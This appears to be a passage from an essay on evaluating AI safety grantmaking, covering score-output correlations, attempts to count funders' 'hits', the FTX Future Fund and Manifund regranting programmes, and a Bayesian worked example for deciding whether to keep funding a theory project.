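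The two results are compatible because grants with the same score vary enormously in output. A funder with hundreds of grants would benefit from a 15% higher average, but one choosing between two good theory teams would get little help from their scores. The correlation between score and output in the re-examined group was about 0.09, close to the 0.1 between partners' scores and returns at the venture firm that Kerr and colleagues studied.

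Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the best fifth of applications and then choose among them by lottery. An AI safety funder could do this for a small part of its theory budget. It could then compare the projects its staff picked with projects drawn by lottery from the same shortlist, which none of these studies could do.

Funders who are good at predicting a grant's outputs may still be poor at predicting how much it reduces risk. The figures for Open Philanthropy's staff imply a correlation of about 0.38 between their forecasts and the results. Nobody knows even roughly how strongly a grant's outputs correlate with how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but suppose the correlation is 0.3 and staff have no other insight into that risk. Their forecasts would then have a correlation of only 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.11 with reduced risk.

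### Has anyone counted the hits?

If a few successes produce most of the value, a funder can judge a whole portfolio by adding up the value of those successes and dividing by its total spending. Peter Hurford proposed this method in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* because he wanted to know whether to take bigger risks in his own projects. He worried that a funder with poor judgement would in effect be giving at random. He suggested checking whether the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 justified all their spending.

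Hurford offered $1,500 for an answer and later raised it to $2,000. A volunteer began work on a more detailed plan to compare 40 grants from risk-taking and evidence-led funders, with the funders' names hidden from the judges. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the original idea wasn't feasible. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed usually started after 2000.

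No one seems to have completed such a count for AI safety either. Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says funders like it have a "strong track record" of starting valuable organisations and careers. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, lists the organisation's biggest wins but does not count its failures.

One of Berger's examples is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. When Coefficient first funded it, with $250,000 in 2019, MATS was a student side project, and its first class had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger remembers that many of his most important grantees didn't look special at first. If he is right, Coefficient may have succeeded more by making many small grants and noticing which grantees did well than by recognising winners at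 the start.

Berger acknowledges in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders learn less from long shots than from well-studied programmes, but thinks the potential benefits can more than make up for this. That is true only if funders estimate those benefits reasonably well. He also says some of Coefficient's largest regrets are about neglected causes it was slow to fund, such as lead poisoning. A count of hits and misses among its grants would omit those mistakes.

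Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that a few early successes prove the programme's value. This could be right, since one large enough success can make up for every failure. But Richardson, a Manifund employee, thinks the research group Timaeus would probably have found other money without Manifund's early grant, and that the grant mainly helped it start several months sooner (*Reviewing AI safety regranting*, 2025).

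Suppose the grant brought Timaeus's work forward by four months. That alone would be worth the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors have given away only if a year of the group's research is worth more than about $15 million. Deciding whether it is requires the kind of judgement that the count was supposed to test.

Adding up the spending is easier than it was in 2017, because Manifund's *Trace* database could supply much of the total, despite its gaps. Judges could then rate a random sample of old grants without knowing who had funded them, as Hurford's volunteer planned to do. GiveWell has also said it will score its forecasts every year and compare the results of past grants with what it expected.

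### The Future Fund's regrantors

In 2022 the Future Fund, a new philanthropy, tried making grants quickly and on a large scale, based on individual judgement. Its money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. A jury later found FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, guilty of fraud.

Like Manifund later, the FTX Future Fund gave budgets to outside regrantors. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) says that staff checked recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest, and consistency with the fund's mission and tax status. They usually finished within 72 hours. According to the fund's first public update, more than 100 regrantors had budgets by mid-June, and together they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these, worth $11 million, were for AI. More than half the regrantors had not made any grants.

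The fund's staff were pleased. They wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects, and they thought the programme was avoiding waste better than expected, though it was too early to be sure. As evidence, they estimated that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. But that shows only that the regrantors and the staff agreed, and both could have been wrong.

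The fund had set up a better test by partly randomising who got a budget and who could only recommend grants. It planned to review the quality of the grants in October, but FTX collapsed the following month, and no such review seems to have appeared.

The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes grantees who had lost their funding or feared they would have to pay it back. The funder's collapse caused this harm, and it would have hurt the best-chosen projects just as much. If a project stopped because its second payment never arrived, its failure is not evidence that a regrantor chose badly.

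Four years later, Young (2026) asked about the grants rather than the fraud in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* He had heard that people performed for regrantors in their friend groups, and that one regrantor had funded people he or she found attractive. Austin Chen of Manifund thought the major errors were failures to make good grants. The fund had kept regrantors' names secret, hoping to avoid distorting relationships in the community, but Chen doubted that this had worked. Manifund names its regrantors publicly.

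This evidence is thin because only Young and Chen took part in the early discussion, Young's stories were second-hand, and neither identified a particular grant that did harm. But favouritism is a plausible danger when one person can fund friends in secret, and a funder can guard against it by publishing names, reasons and conflicts of interest, without slowing down much.

Abundant funding may also have lowered standards. In July 2022 a game company received $100,000 to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. In *Review of Past Grants*, the main evaluator says he probably wouldn't make the grant today, partly because it led to no high-quality work and partly because money was unusually plentiful at the time. Philanthropic budgets are growing quickly again, so funders may soon be tempted to lower their standards.

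How funders pay evaluators also matters. The Future Fund paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking, including whether it later funded the projects they started. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of what they recommend. An evaluator who recommended $1 million for B would earn $20,000, whether or not B was a good bet. The platform could hold back half of that fee until an independent reviewer rated the recommendation a year later.

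### Evidence for B before it pays off

Suppose a funder has paid $300,000 for B's first year and must decide whether to pay $700,000 for the other two. The investigator who recommended B still puts its chance of success at 1 in 100. A colleague doubts that anyone can predict which theories will succeed, and gives B the average chance, 1 in 400. At that chance, another $700,000 would return $1.40 per dollar. To return $3 per dollar, B's chance would have to be at least 1 in 190.

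The colleague can update on new evidence with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the theory is sound ÷ chance if it is worthless).

B needs a ratio of at least 2.1. The table's figures for predictions come from the earlier exam with 40 small models, and its other figures are invented.

| Evidence after a year | Chance if sound | Chance if worthless | New chance of success | Good per further dollar |
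|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 26 of 40 predictions are right | 81% | 4% | 1 in 21 | $28 |
| A hostile reviewer accepts the main argument | 40% | 10% | 1 in 100 | $5.70 |
| Another research team uses the theory | 50% | 30% | 1 in 240 | $2.40 |
| A computer has checked the proof of a theorem | 90% | 75% | 1 in 330 | $1.70 |

On these figures, either good predictions or a convinced critic would justify the second instalment. Even together, adoption and a checked proof would not quite justify it, at about $2.90 per dollar if the two were independent.

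**Correct predictions about new models** are the strongest sign because a worthless theory would rarely produce them by luck. But B's team could make them with an ordinary prediction program instead of its theory. If 40% of teams with worthless theories could pass that way, the return would fall from $28 to $2.90, just below the bar. To prevent this, the examiner could run such a program too and require B's team to beat it. The team should also register every prediction in advance so that it can't publish only the correct ones.

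Surprising predictions are stronger evidence when they come true. Suppose B's team says there is a 70% chance that a company's next model will develop a particular unintended goal, and outside experts say 10%. If the goal appears, the ratio is 7, so this one prediction would be enough, provided the experts' 10% is a fair estimate of the goal's probability if the theory were worthless.

A hostile reviewer is someone who expected the theory to fail. The team could game the review by suggesting a friendly rival, or by getting a real critic to accept a minor claim and reporting that as agreement with the whole theory. The funder should choose the reviewer, ask for the main objection in writing before the year begins, and pay the same fee whatever the verdict. If the reviewer refuses to accept the theory, that is weaker evidence than if they accept it, because they may just be stubborn.

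**Adoption by other researchers** is easier to see but easier to manufacture. Friendly groups can cite each other, and a fashionable theory can spread without being right. Richardson praises Timaeus for its papers, its talks at leading AI companies, and endorsements from respected researchers, but admits he can't judge for himself how likely its approach is to succeed. He also mentions that it later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Timaeus's co-founder Jesse Hoogland says the public record of Manifund's grant helped the group win later funding, so the later grant was not fully independent evidence. For B, a better sign would be an unconnected team using the theory to choose between two ways of training a model, in an experiment that would have failed if the theory was wrong.

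Machine-checked proofs are becoming much cheaper. Researchers write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, and they can write many of these formal proofs. A funder therefore has less need to pay a mathematician to look for errors.

But a checked proof doesn't show that the theorem applies to real AI systems, and B's team could define "unintended goal" so narrowly that the theorem is almost empty. As proofs get easier to produce, teams with worthless theories can produce them too, so a proof is weaker evidence that a project is worth funding. The ability to prove or disprove claims easily may be more useful for stopping projects. If an AI system found a counterexample to B's central claim in the first month, the funder could save most of its money.

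The funder could make a proof stronger evidence by agreeing on the theorem and its definitions in advance and paying someone else to test its assumptions. If B's theorem assumes that small changes to the training data cause only small changes in a model's behaviour, an examiner could train 40 pairs of models on nearly identical data and compare the models in each pair. If they behaved very differently in 15 pairs, the theorem would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to those models. If they behaved alike in 39 pairs, the funder would know that the assumption held for at least some real systems. If 60% of sound theories and 15% of worthless ones could pass both the proof check and this experiment, the ratio would be 4, high enough to justify funding B's next two years.
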